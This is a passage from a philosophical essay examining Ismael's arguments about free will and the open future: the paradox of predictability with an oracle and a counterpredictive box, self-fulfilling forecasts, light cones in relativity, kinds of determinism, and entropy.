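Ismael doesn't need Levi's rule, and it would fit badly with her acceptance that she can often predict herself. Omar has to decide, and his decision affects what happens, whether he began with a probability of 70% or without assigning one.

The dispute matters more for Ismael's claim that an agent can't treat anything about its choice as settled until it decides. If Levi or Fernandes is right, an agent certain of its choice would no longer be deliberating, so some uncertainty would be part of having an open future. If Hieronymi is right, uncertainty isn't needed, and Ismael would have to say that the future is open simply because it depends on the decision.

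That would also help her answer Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, who ask how the limits on an embedded agent could be more than limits on what it knows. A gap in Omar's beliefs is a limit on what he knows, but his treatment depends on his decision because of how he and the hospital work, and the nurse can recognise that dependence as well as he can.

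## Could a machine inside a deterministic world predict everything?

Omar can forecast his own choice fairly well, and a nurse with better data might forecast it more accurately. Laplace's intelligence would get it right every time, but Laplace didn't say where that intelligence was or what would happen if Omar heard its forecast. Suppose it is a machine made of ordinary matter in the same universe as Omar. Ismael calls such a machine a natural oracle, meaning a part of the universe that can predict every future event from knowledge of the past. Determinism seems to allow one, because if today's state and the laws fix tomorrow's state, a machine given both should only have to do the calculation.

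### A box with two lights

Ismael tests this idea with a counterpredictive device, a box that has a red light, a green light and an input for predictions. If somebody enters "green", the box flashes red, and if somebody enters "red", it flashes green.

The box is simple. It could be two crossed wires, or a one-line program that takes in 0 or 1 and outputs the other digit. Its output is also easy to predict when someone else supplies the input. If a child enters "red", anyone who has read the instructions can tell that green will flash.

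In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a similar contest with a fixed schedule. The oracle has as long as it needs to calculate, it knows the laws and the wiring, and its builders have told it what the box is for. It must enter its prediction at 11:59. At noon, the green light comes on if the oracle entered "red", and the red light comes on if it entered "green". Refusing to answer would not count as predicting.

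More knowledge won't help, because the oracle already has complete information about the box and can calculate from it that its prediction will fail. A faster processor won't help either, because the box only has to react to what the oracle enters, and a minute is enough time for that.

Two plausible arguments lead to opposite conclusions. If determinism is true, the state of the world at breakfast fixes which light comes on at noon, so a machine that knew this state ought to predict the light correctly. But any prediction it enters causes events that make the prediction wrong.

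Ismael argues that the puzzle does not depend on calling the input a "prediction", which is a matter of meaning rather than physics. We can drop the word and say that the oracle carries information from the past to a place where the box can react to it. By hypothesis, that information is enough to fix what the box does.

### From Popper to Ismael

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a physical machine can't fully predict itself. According to Takács, he based this on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel had proved, roughly, that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, and would be even if classical physics were true. The box doesn't support that conclusion, since both it and the oracle can follow deterministic laws throughout.

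In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven argued that some human behavior is impossible to predict. He imagined a person or robot set on doing the opposite of what a predictor expects. Nobody reveals the prediction, but the person or robot works it out using the same information and computing power as the predictor.

Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven meant this unpredictability to hold however much the predictor knew and could calculate. They reply that he assumed without argument that both the predictor and the defiant person had time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the defiant person will calculate, while the defiant person has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Ismael's version avoids this problem because the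 box receives the prediction and has nothing to work out.

Imperfect measurement doesn't solve the puzzle either, even though small errors grow over time. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a builder could make the box insensitive to small errors, for instance by having its light depend on whether a lever is anywhere within a wide range. If the box also acts soon, a good but imperfect predictor should still be able to foresee what it will do.

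In 2010 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the discussion by separating two kinds of predictability. As Takács presents their view, an external predictor is outside the universe and has no effect on it, while an embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its prediction is a physical event with effects. The paradox requires an embedded predictor, a prediction that reaches the system it is about, and a system that then does the opposite of what was predicted.

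Algebra shows why the embedded predictor can't be right. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green, and let P be the light that the oracle names and A the light that comes on. The state of the world at breakfast and the laws together fix both P and A. An outside observer can set her own prediction, P*, equal to A. The oracle is right only if P = A, but the box ensures that A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, so P would have to be ½, but it can only be 0 or 1.

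Determinism still fixes what happens. Suppose the oracle's builders programmed it to enter "green" whenever any entry would be wrong. It will then enter "green", and the box will flash red. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the oracle can compute the correct result beforehand and store it in its memory. The stored result is a physical event inside the universe, and it is true, but the oracle can't reveal it to the box without making it false.

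### Which forecasts survive being published?

Many forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, and the box is an extreme case. Let f(p) be the outcome if a forecaster announces p. The announcement comes true only if f(p) = p, in which case p is called a *fixed point* of f. With two possible outcomes, a system can react to the announcement in only four ways.

| Reaction | Outcome if the forecast is 0 | Outcome if the forecast is 1 | Forecasts that come true |
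|---|---|---|---|
| Does 0 regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does what the forecaster announces | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

A diner who will order the soup whatever anybody says is easy to forecast in public. If a diner always orders what people predict, either prediction will be correct, much as Omar can affirm either decision without error. This is positive interference. The box in the last row produces negative interference, in which making a prediction causes it to be false.

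Forecasts of quantities leave more room for success. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that if a newspaper forecasts a share p of the vote for a candidate, her actual share is

v = 0.38 + 0.30p

If the newspaper forecasts 40%, she gets 50%. If it forecasts 50%, she gets 53%, and if it forecasts 60%, she gets 56%. To find a forecast that comes true, set v equal to p:

p = 0.38 + 0.30p

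0.70p = 0.38

p ≈ 0.543

A forecast of about 54.3% therefore comes true, even though publishing it changes how people vote. If the newspaper could rerun the election, using each result as its next forecast, its forecasts would go from 40% to 50%, 53%, 53.9% and 54.2%, approaching 54.3%. But it gets only one attempt, so it has to know in advance how voters will react to the forecast as well as how they intend to vote.

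The existence of a true forecast doesn't depend on these particular numbers. On a graph of the result against the forecast, both from 0% to 100%, a forecast is true where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't end above it, because nobody gets more than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal. In 1954 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning to show that correct public election forecasts are possible, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, did the same for economic predictions such as prices. Both relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends the argument to several quantities at once.

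A published forecast can come true even if voters react against it. If they prefer an underdog, so that a forecast of p gives the candidate a vote share of v = 0.70 − 0.30p, a forecast of about 53.8% comes true. But a true forecast may be impossible if the voters' reaction changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the candidate's supporters stay at home if the newspaper forecasts more than 50%, leaving her with 48%, but otherwise turn out to vote and give her 52%. Every forecast the newspaper could publish is then wrong.

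The same goes for machines. Suppose a single lamp replaces the box's two lights. Its brightness can be anything from 0 to 1, and it responds to a forecast of p with a brightness of 1 − p. Like the box, the lamp is built to oppose the forecast, but a forecast of 0.5 comes true. Its designer needs a sudden switch to defeat every forecast. A real switch might instead be a very steep slope, with the brightness falling from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.4995 to 0.5005. A forecast of exactly 0.5 would still come true, but one of 0.5005 would leave the lamp dark, so the fixed point would be of little practical use.

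### The resemblance to time travel

Ismael compares the oracle and the box to a time-travel paradox described by the philosopher of physics John Earman. A rocket is programmed to fire a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if a sensor detects the returning probe. If the rocket fires the probe, the sensor detects it in time to stop the rocket from firing. If the rocket doesn't fire, there is no probe to detect, so the rocket fires.

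Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, says that people now recognise a loophole in the once-accepted argument that this contradiction rules out such a rocket. The set-up has consistent histories, including ones in which the sensor misses the probe or the switch sticks. A mechanism that responds by degrees may also settle into an intermediate state, as the physicists John Wheeler and Richard Feynman explained in 1949. For example, a weak launch might turn the switch halfway on, which allows only a weak launch. This is a fixed point like the half-bright lamp. Ismael notes that counterpredictive devices won't generally allow such a solution.

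In the best-known time-travel story, someone goes back to kill his grandfather before his father is conceived, but an accident always stops him, such as slipping on a banana peel. If the world allows time travel, its starting conditions must ensure that such an accident happens whenever one is needed.

In a deterministic world, full information about the past is also information about the future, so giving it to the box resembles sending the probe back in time. The oracle and the box appear to need similar luck, because either the oracle must miscalculate or the box must jam every time anyone runs the experiment. Such restrictions might not be surprising in a world with time travel, but they would be very surprising in an ordinary deterministic world, whose local laws place no such limits on how things start out. Ismael concludes that determinism does not make natural oracles possible, because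 no subsystem can hold the total state of the universe.

She also explains why the box would defeat even a predictor with complete information. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so to predict the flash, the oracle has to predict its own prediction. Doing so gives it a new fact to take into account, and it has to revise its answer. Information about the past doesn't solve this problem, because the past affects the flash only through the prediction. Given what the oracle enters, nothing else about that morning changes the probability of the flash.

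Ismael infers that any calculation to predict the flash will fail. This is right about any prediction the oracle enters, but too strong if it also covers the result in the oracle's memory. That result can be correct because the box doesn't react to it. A different box that could read the memory would make that result wrong too.

Most predictions don't interfere with what they predict. Forecasting the tides in New Zealand, for example, has no noticeable effect on them. But interference is common when people react to what others expect of them.

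### Does the impossibility need an explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox can be resolved without denying that natural oracles are possible. Suppose a man claims to predict correctly that his wife will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, but adds that she will hear his prediction and therefore choose something else. He has contradicted himself, which we can see without a theory of physics. The same problem arises for a being that receives news from the future without calculating anything, so the paradox doesn't depend on determinism.

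They seem to be right that we can't tell from the contradiction which part of the story is impossible. It rules out a correct prediction that reaches a working box, but not a world in which an oracle never meets one. So the argument against natural oracles has to rest on Ismael's claim about the total state.

Dorst agrees that we don't strictly need an explanation but thinks we should prefer to have one, just as mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows *why* it is true. He imagines a researcher, Avi, who has made an educated guess about the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a box, use her guess to calculate what the box will do, and feed it the result. If he calculates correctly and the box works, her guess must have been wrong. Revising the guess won't help, because Trey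 will use whichever one she settles on. Strangely, Trey's plan should make her less confident about the distant past, and Dorst says it even gives her a reason to placate him.

Avi is a problem for Ismael's solution because she only has to guess. Even if nobody in the universe can *know* its total state, someone might guess it correctly by luck. Limits on knowledge don't explain why Avi can't be lucky when there is a box in her future.

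Dorst prefers the solution in Ismael's 2016 book, where she treats the laws as summaries of everything that ever happens. He compares guessing the laws to naming a tune by playing a note on the same piano that is playing the tune. If someone has rigged which note stands for which answer, each guess changes the tune and becomes wrong as a result. Avi's guess and the box's response are likewise among the events that the laws summarise.

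Dorst accepts that this solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete pattern is already there for Avi to guess. He therefore needs a view on which only the present exists, or one on which reality grows as time passes, and he admits that the first looks incompatible with some of our best physics. Ismael would find this solution hard to accept, because she builds her account on the four-dimensional universe of relativity.

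A simpler explanation is that the state Avi is guessing includes the causes of her guess. Suppose she correctly guesses that the state is S. Trey calculates from S, correctly, that the red light will come on. He tells the box, which turns on the green light instead. This is a contradiction, because S is the true state and so the red light must come on. Therefore no possible state of the universe can lead both to a correct guess and to a working box that receives the result. In every history that ends with Trey's success, Avi had already guessed something wrong, so her guess doesn't have to change the past to be wrong.

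Dorst could object that this doesn't explain what stops Avi from guessing correctly, but there doesn't have to be a single explanation. In a knockout tournament with 64 players, the format guarantees that 63 will lose, though each loses for different reasons. Similarly, Avi might misread an instrument in one history and overlook a galaxy in another. Almost any guess about the complete state of the universe would be wrong anyway, so her failure isn't the kind of suspicious coincidence that time travel requires.

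### Could an outside observer fail too?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks that even a predictor outside the universe could be wrong. As Takács reports his argument, such a predictor must still use a definite procedure to derive its answer from the initial state and the laws. If the universe can run that procedure, an agent inside it might run the procedure, learn what it is predicted to do, and do the opposite. The procedure would then give the wrong answer, even to a predictor outside the universe.

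Gijsbers bases this on Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, we could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. It would run forever if the prediction was that it stops, and stop if the prediction was that it runs forever, so the tester would be wrong either way. Gijsbers argues that every version of the paradox comes from undecidability of this kind.

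Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability explains every version. The box with two lights is a counterexample, because someone who knows what the oracle will enter can work out which light will come on. He also finds Gijsbers's example artificial, because the agent in it has no contact with the external predictor, can't know that the predictor exists, and couldn't respond if it switched procedures. Rummens suggests dropping the idea of external predictability, because nobody has said clearly what powers such a predictor has.

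John Conway's Game of Life helps settle this dispute. It is a grid of cells, each occupied or empty, and simple rules fix each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can work as computers. An outside observer who knows the finite starting pattern can correctly predict the grid's state after 1,000 steps by calculating one step at a time. A computer inside the grid that tried the same calculation would have to simulate itself doing the simulation. It would fall behind the grid, so at step 1,000 it would not yet have a prediction that it could defy.

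Some questions have no deadline, such as whether a pattern will *ever* die out. No general procedure can answer this for every pattern, even for an observer outside the grid. So Gijsbers is right that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws doesn't guarantee an answer to every question about the future. But the question of which light comes on at noon has a deadline, so an outside observer who can simulate the world step by step can answer it.

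Takács agrees with Gijsbers and thinks the deeper problem is self-prediction. She adapts an example from the physicist Donald MacKay, who in the 1960s imagined a brain that worked as mechanically as a clock. In her version, Peter reads a prediction of what his brain will decide on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction, which was based on his brain's earlier state, may be out of date. A corrected prediction would change his brain again, and so on. She concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty.

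That doesn't follow, because a brain that has changed may still make the same decision. Reading "You will vote yes" might alter thousands of details in Peter's brain without altering his vote, in which case "yes" is a fixed point. Hieronymi's example of a woman who believes she will adopt a child is similar.

### Defying a prediction and being free

Takács hopes to remove an obstacle to free will. She starts from the idea that a free act is one that no predictor could calculate in advance, though she grants that the paradox does little to explain what freedom is. The box is a good reason to reject that idea, because it falsifies every prediction it receives and nobody thinks it is free. Ismael's order in a restaurant, too, can be predictable and still be her own choice.

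The paradox doesn't make the box unpredictable to everyone. Somebody could build a box to defeat any oracle that has to reveal its predictions, but a second machine that kept its own predictions hidden could predict both the oracle's entry and the box's response. To defeat the second machine, somebody would need to build another box with access to that machine's predictions. Each predictor has trouble predicting events that its own predictions influence, and these events differ from one predictor to the next.

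Staying quiet isn't always enough, because, as Rummens observes, a forecaster who secretly uses a prediction may give it away. Suppose Omar's sister foresees that he will choose the operation and books a week off work to look after him. If he finds out, he can guess what she expects and react to it. The paradox therefore extends beyond the forced pairing of an oracle and a box to any predictor that acts on its forecasts among people who can notice and respond. Whether such a forecast fails still depends on how they respond, and many people won't mind doing what others expect.

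In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of her book, Ismael (2016) asks whether a person could adopt a policy of doing the opposite of whatever somebody with full knowledge of the laws and the initial conditions predicts. Most people would say that they could adopt this policy and carry it out. The box shows that determinism doesn't prevent this. This answers one fear about determinism, that Omar might open an envelope, read the name of the treatment he is going to choose, and find himself unable to choose the other one. Determinism doesn't imply that anyone could write a note that would be right however he reacted to it. If he would choose the operation whatever the note said, someone could write a true note, but it would be true because of what he would choose.

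A defender of the consequence argument can accept all this. If determinism is true, the past and the laws fix which note Omar receives and how he reacts to it, just as they fix what the oracle enters and which light comes on. To answer the argument, Ismael has to examine what "the past" includes and whether the part that can affect Omar is enough to fix his choice.

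## Does the past already fix what an agent will do?

Ismael argues that until Omar decides, the events that could have affected him are not enough to fix his decision. A critic can disagree even while accepting that no machine could reliably tell Omar what he will choose. On the critic's view, the past has already fixed his choice, and the future is open to him only as the contents of a sealed envelope are open to someone who hasn't read them. Ismael starts with Newton's physics, but most of her argument rests on relativity.

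### A list of everything that has happened

Suppose Omar lives in a Newtonian universe, and somebody lists every event in it up to one second before ten o'clock. Let C be the events on the list, L the laws, and e his decision at ten to have the operation. Ismael asks whether the laws allow a history that includes everything in C but not e. They do. We can add a stone that isn't on the list and is moving fast enough to come through the window and knock Omar out before he speaks. Everything on the list still happens, but the decision doesn't. So

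C and L do not entail e.

C, L and "C is everything there is" do entail e.

This is easiest to see with forces that act on contact. Newton's gravity, by contrast, acts instantly over any distance, so an extra stone would have pulled very slightly on everything in the list all along. An exact record of how things had moved might then contain a clue that something was missing from the list.

A critic will reply that completeness is a fact about the past too. "No stone was heading for the window" describes the world before ten just as much as "There was a clock on the wall" does. If the past includes what wasn't there as well as what was, then the past and the laws do entail Omar's decision. The consequence argument starts from a complete description of the universe, so it already includes this fact.

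In *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, Ismael distinguishes first-order facts about what happens in particular places from higher-order facts about how those facts relate to the whole. Completeness is a higher-order fact, and Ismael adds in the 2019 paper that it "isn't itself a causal agent". A creature inside the universe could collect events forever without learning that it had them all.

This is a good reply to someone who imagines the past producing Omar's decision, but the critic's point was about what the past entails. Ismael describes first-order facts as facts about the contents of regions of space-time, and a region can be empty. Instead of listing events, we could go through space one cubic metre at a time and write "empty" wherever there was nothing. That list would rule out an extra stone. The Newtonian argument therefore shows that no limited part of the past fixes what Omar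 does, but the whole of it still might.

Ismael has since conceded roughly this. In her 2025 response, she writes that in a Newtonian world with deterministic laws, a fixed past also fixes the future, which can be open only in the sense that nobody knows it. She needs relativity to show that the future is open in any stronger sense.

### Ten seconds back and one second ahead

According to relativity, no influence travels faster than light. For Omar at one second before ten, this limit divides all other events into three groups. His past light cone contains the events that could have affected him by then, and his future light cone contains the events he could still affect. All other events are in the absolute elsewhere, too far away for a signal to pass between them and Omar at that moment. Ismael mostly works with Minkowski space-time, the space-time of special relativity, which leaves out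 gravity.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, a distance called a light-second. An event that happened ten seconds ago by Omar's clock can have affected him by now only if it was within 10 light-seconds of him. An event up to 11 light-seconds away at that time could still affect his decision at ten, which is one second from now. Between these two distances is a hollow shell about 300,000 kilometres thick. Events that happened there ten seconds ago cannot have affected Omar yet, but they could affect what he decides.

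If we look at the universe T seconds ago and the decision is d seconds away, then

distance from which events can affect Omar now = T light-seconds

distance from which events can affect his decision = T + d light-seconds

thickness of the shell = d light-seconds

With T = 10 and d = 1, the larger sphere has 11³/10³, or about 1.33, times the volume of the smaller one. The shell remains however far back we look. A million years ago it was a million light-years away, but still one light-second thick. It disappears only when d reaches zero, which is when Omar decides. Ismael sums this up as "as one gets more future, one also gets more past".

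Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate the point with Larry Niven's 1966 story "At the Core". A traveller with a faster-than-light ship discovers that the centre of the galaxy has exploded and that deadly radiation is heading for Earth. Nobody on Earth can see it coming, because the radiation travels as fast as the light from the explosion.

We can describe what is missing from Omar's past either as what was in the shell ten seconds ago or as the influences that reach him during the last second. Ismael says that, given the laws, the two descriptions contain the same information. The same kind of gap in information explains why the oracle can't predict the box with two lights. If it has to enter its prediction at 11:59 for a flash at noon, it can't yet know about anything in a shell 60 light-seconds (18 million kilometres) thick.

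Ismael argues that relativity doesn't support the natural view that the events in the shell have already happened and their effects are on the way, because observers who move differently can disagree about whether a distant event has happened yet. People think of space in this way when they look across a landscape and assume the far hills were there before they came into view.

Suppose there was a flash 10.5 light-seconds east of Omar, ten seconds ago by his clock. A traveller now passes him, heading west at 96% of the speed of light. To find when the flash happens by her clock, counting from the moment she passes him, let t be the time by Omar's clock, x the distance east in light-seconds, and v her eastward velocity as a fraction of the speed of light. Here t = −10, x = 10.5 and v = −0.96, so

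t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²) = (−10 + 0.96 × 10.5) / 0.28 ≈ 0.29

For the traveller, the flash happens about 0.29 seconds *after* she passes Omar. Relativity gives no reason to prefer his answer to hers.

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what this means for the future. Savitt puts Hilary Putnam and Roger Penrose on one side and Howard Stein on the other. Putnam argued that because there is no universal present, future events must be as real as present ones. Stein replied that, for a given point in space and time, we can count only the events in its past light cone as having already happened. Ismael's position is close to Stein's.

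### Three kinds of determinism

Ismael thinks that the word "determinism" covers three claims that people tend to run together.

| Name | What it claims | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Local microdeterminism | The initial state of any system, plus whatever reaches it from outside, fixes how it develops | Yes |
| Laplacean determinism | The state of the universe across the whole of space fixes the future of the whole universe | Yes |
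| Causal determinism | Earlier events necessitate every event | No |

Her answers apply to Newton's mechanics and to classical electromagnetism in Minkowski space-time. She argues that local microdeterminism is enough to produce Laplacean determinism, and compares this with the conservation of energy. If no local exchange creates or destroys energy, the total stays the same without any further law. Similarly, if every system responds in a fixed way to what reaches it, the universe can develop in only one way. She also defends Laplace, who specified that the intelligence he imagined would have to know *all* the items in nature.

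Whether causal determinism fails depends on what "earlier events" means. Ismael accepts that the contents of the larger sphere, 11 light-seconds in radius, are enough to fix Omar's decision. Those events all happened eleven seconds before the decision by his clock, and all observers agree that they came first. In this sense, earlier events do necessitate his decision. But relativity rules out the claim that they were all in Omar's past light cone at some moment before he decided. Ismael needs to reject this claim, but her definition of causal determinism doesn't clearly include it.

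### Falling stones and distant events

Suppose a stone dropped from a bridge is one second from hitting the water. The events in its past light cone don't guarantee that it will get there, because something from the shell could knock it aside. The stone's future is therefore as open as Omar's in the sense that relativity provides. In 2019, Ismael wrote that because the causal past doesn't fix a human decision in advance, the decision has "the kind of spontaneity that we pretheoretically suppose". But nobody thinks a falling stone has that kind of spontaneity, even though its causal past doesn't fix its fall in advance either.

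Ismael can use her account of self-governance, but not relativity, to distinguish Omar from the stone. She can use relativity only to answer the critic who says that Omar's deliberation makes no difference because the past had already fixed its result.

The shell also contains very little that could affect Omar's decision. His surgeon, his sister, the rest of the Earth and the Moon, about 1.3 light-seconds away, are all well inside the smaller sphere. No other planet comes within 11 light-seconds of Earth. The most noticeable thing to reach him from the shell in the last second would probably be sunlight through the window. Suppose that only one in a billion possible states of the shell would make him choose differently. The events in his past light cone would then leave his decision open in principle, but he would almost certainly choose the operation.

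If Omar deliberates all night, the shell is much thicker and small disturbances have longer to grow. But this doesn't give him more control, since a burst of radiation from space is no more up to him than a random event in an atom.

Ismael agrees with Braddon-Mitchell and Miller that relativity isn't enough for freedom. She points out that the word "freedom" appears in the body of "The Open Universe" only in the title of a book. She says she brought in relativity to answer one argument, that the future only seems open because we don't know what the past and the laws have already fixed.

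Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also doubt that relativity helps explain why the future *feels* open. People have never been able to collect every physical detail in their past light cones, let alone calculate what would follow, and this was just as true while human experience of time was evolving. If being unable to predict the future makes it feel open, these practical limits are enough to explain the feeling, and the impossibility of perfect prediction in principle adds nothing. This seems right, and it means Ismael has to explain the feeling by how agents use their predictions.

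### Looking back at a decision

Rovelli thinks the argument from relativity is correct but redundant, since there are many other reasons why nobody has enough information to predict the future. He says many physicists are puzzled instead because Omar's decision seems to have been fixed all along, even if nobody could have known it. After Omar has decided, someone could eventually gather the data about the larger sphere, and under deterministic laws those data are compatible with only one decision.

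Rovelli adds that the puzzle would return inside a perfectly isolated box. Suppose Omar makes his decision in a hospital room that nothing can get into. The shell no longer matters, so the contents of the room at nine o'clock are enough to fix what he decides at ten. If the openness of his future came from relativity, he would lose it when the room was sealed. Yet he would still have to compare the medicine with the operation, and his decision would still depend on that comparison. Replying to another commentator, Ismael says that nothing in the actual world is completely isolated. That is true, but it would be strange if Omar's future were open only because something outside could affect the room.

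Ismael states the retrospective objection in a stronger form. Suppose that at the moment of her death she could look at all the events in her past light cone that happened at some time long before she was born. Those events would fix everything she had ever done. She would naturally conclude that her choices had *already* been determined while she lay awake trying to make them. She replies that this "already" has no legitimate meaning in relativity. At the time of each choice, many of the events needed to fix it were in her absolute elsewhere, so they weren't part of her past.

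In her 2019 paper, Ismael extends the same idea to the end of time. If we could follow a path through space-time that far, its final past light cone would contain everything that had ever affected anything on that path. A slice of that cone from shortly after the Big Bang would be enough to fix all of it. But no one on the path could have had this information before the end, so she calls information about the total state "information from the future".

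This answers the claim that Omar's choice was already fixed at one second before ten. But a critic can drop the word "already" and say only that events outside Omar's control were enough to fix his decision. The consequence argument can then start from the state of a sphere 100 million light-years in radius, 100 million years before he decides. Everything in that sphere is in the past light cone of his decision, and he has no control over any of it. That state and the laws together entail what he will choose.

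Ismael could reply that some of those events weren't fixed for Omar while he was deliberating. In 2019, she gave several meanings for "fixed", including "lies in the causal past" and "unalterable from here and now". For most purposes the same events fit both meanings, but events in the absolute elsewhere fit only the second. The flash 10.5 light-seconds away, for example, isn't in Omar's causal past one second before ten, but he can't do anything about it. In the same paper, Ismael said that events in the absolute elsewhere have the same status as events in the future. By 2025, she was saying that they belong with neither the past nor the future. The later view seems better, but Omar still can't influence those events, and the consequence argument only requires them to be outside his control.

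Ismael doesn't claim to have removed the puzzle. She says the future is completely open when we look forward, but when we look back, it seems that things couldn't have gone differently. Relativity does show that an agent's past never contains everything needed to fix a decision before the agent makes it. But to answer the consequence argument, she still has to deny that the past is entirely outside our control or deny that the laws are.

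### Unstable beliefs and an unstable world

Ismael's other reason for thinking that openness is more than ignorance is that Omar's thoughts about his choice help settle what he chooses. By Ismael's account, Zhu suspects that she slides from "instability of representations to representations of instability". Omar may keep changing his mind about whether to have the operation, but it doesn't follow that anything outside his mind is changing.

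Ismael meant her cases of the detective and the patient to answer this objection. She says she isn't sliding from representation to reality, because she denies that we can keep them separate in the patient's case. His thoughts are events in the world, and they affect other events through his body.

Pearl's notation for an intervention makes the difference clear. Suppose somebody could set the detective's belief from outside, by giving her a pill that makes her suspect the butler or the husband. The probability that the butler did it would stay the same:

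P(butler guilty | do(suspect butler)) = P(butler guilty | do(suspect husband))

A good detective's suspicions are still evidence, because clues left by the murderer influence them. But the influence doesn't run the other way. If somebody could set Omar's decision, the figures from his case would give

P(operation | do(decide for it)) = 0.95

P(operation | do(decide against it)) = 0.10

Ismael explains that she calls a fact "stable" when it is independent of a particular act of representing it, not when it is unchanging. The murderer's identity, for example, is stable relative to the detective's suspicions. Whether Omar has the operation depends on his decision, so it isn't stable relative to that decision.

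This answers much of Zhu's objection, but it doesn't show that the future changes while Omar is deciding. Suppose he favours the operation at two in the morning, the medicine at three and the operation again at four, and finally has the operation. Even while he favoured the medicine, it was true that he would have the operation. The outcome depended on his final decision, and on his earlier thoughts only as far as they led to it. When Ismael describes the world as "swinging in the wind between different possible futures", she makes it sound as if the outcome moved back and forth as he changed his mind. Her argument supports only the claim that the outcome depends on what he decides.

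Ismael makes a similar leap in "The Open Universe". She says that even a materialist should deny that there is a mind-independent world, because the world includes minds and their effects. But a world that minds helped to produce can still be independent of what anyone believes about it now. A house depends on the architect who designed it, but once it is built, it stays there whatever the architect thinks. Omar's operation depends on his mind more directly, because he is still deciding whether it will happen.

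Zhu also worries that the argument would make the past unstable, since people find new evidence about it and lose old evidence. Ismael replies that the detective would be right to treat the murderer's identity as settled even if nobody ever solved the case. It is enough that a physically possible measurement could still recover the answer, whether or not anyone has the technology to make it.

### A and B

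In 1908 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart distinguished two ways of ordering events. In the A-series, events are past, present or future, and each moves from the future through the present into the past. In the B-series, events are earlier or later than one another, and this order never changes. Omar's decision at ten is always later than his breakfast, but it is in the future only until he makes it. Philosophers who think the B-series is all there is to time usually regard the open future as something people add from their own point of view.

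Natalja Deng, another of the commentators, thinks Ismael returns to a way of thinking from before this split. As Ismael summarises her reading, Deng replaces the two series with "pre-A" and "pre-B". Pre-B is the view from outside, in Ismael's sense, and pre-A is the sequence of views from inside as someone lives through them. Physicists mostly need pre-B, while people making decisions mostly need pre-A. Neither is complete without the other, because people learn about the unchanging order through their experience, which is itself part of that order.

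Ismael accepts this reading and calls it deeply insightful. It fits her example of what she will eat for breakfast on 1 January 2026, which is open beforehand and fixed afterwards. Both descriptions can be true, just as one person can correctly say on Monday that a concert is tomorrow and another can correctly say on Wednesday that it was yesterday. Each description belongs to a different time in her life, so nothing about the breakfast itself has to change from open to fixed.

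Deng goes further and calls the B-theory, the view that the B-series is all there is to time, an intellectual mirage. Its defenders may not see why they have to give anything up. They can agree that Omar's deliberation is an event in the series, that it affects later events, and that his future looks open from where he is. Ismael has a good argument against those who call that openness an illusion, since Omar's decision does make a difference, but B-theorists don't have to call it an illusion.

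Deng ends by asking why being part of the universe should give us Penrose's "relentless" feeling that time moves forward, and why that feeling should have a direction. She also asks how self-reference does more than locate an agent's thoughts among all other events and remind the agent that they are its own. Ismael says she can't give a very sharp answer. She says some parts of our experience come from mistaken beliefs, while others are so central and so hard to correct that they seem to tell us something important. She puts the open future in the second group but admits that this is partly a matter of interpretation. In "The Open Universe", Ismael says self-reference works the same way towards the past and the future, so it can't supply the direction. She thinks the direction comes from the way entropy increases.

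## Why can an agent affect the future but not the past?

If Mara's beliefs about whether she walked on the beach yesterday could change whether she did, yesterday would be as unsettled for her as tomorrow. Neither self-reference nor deterministic laws rule this out, so Ismael has to explain why Mara's thoughts can affect what she does tomorrow but not what she did yesterday.

Mara may have no idea where she left her hat last summer and be almost certain that she will eat lunch tomorrow. She can still skip lunch, but she can do nothing about where she left the hat. Ismael calls this asymmetry the practical arrow. She quotes with approval a passage in which Penrose rejects the suggestion that people simply know more about the past, because the puzzle is about what we feel able to change. Ismael derives the practical arrow from the same physics that explains why we know more about the past,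 adding only that an agent's knowledge affects what it does.

### Footprints and entropy

The macrostate of a footprint in the sand is what people can observe without tracking individual particles, such as its depth and outline. Its microstate is the exact position and momentum of every particle in it. A vast number of microstates share each macrostate, because small rearrangements of the grains would leave the print looking the same.

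Physicists treat each possible microstate as a point in an abstract space, called phase space, which has six dimensions for every particle, three for position and three for momentum. The entropy S of a macrostate depends on the volume V of phase space that its microstates fill:

S = k log V

Here k is a constant. The more ways there are for the particles to produce a macrostate, the higher its entropy.

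Suppose a footprint consists of twelve grains, each either in the hollow or on the ridge beside it. In a fresh print, all twelve are on the ridge, which can happen in only one way. There are 66 arrangements with two grains in the hollow, and 924 with six in the hollow and six on the ridge, which makes the sand level. If the wind keeps moving grains at random, the print will probably fill in, because so many more arrangements are nearly level.

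### Albert's three ingredients

Ismael adopts an account of entropy that the philosopher of physics David Albert set out in 2000. It has three ingredients:

1. *The laws of motion.* These are Newton's laws, which work equally well in both directions in time.
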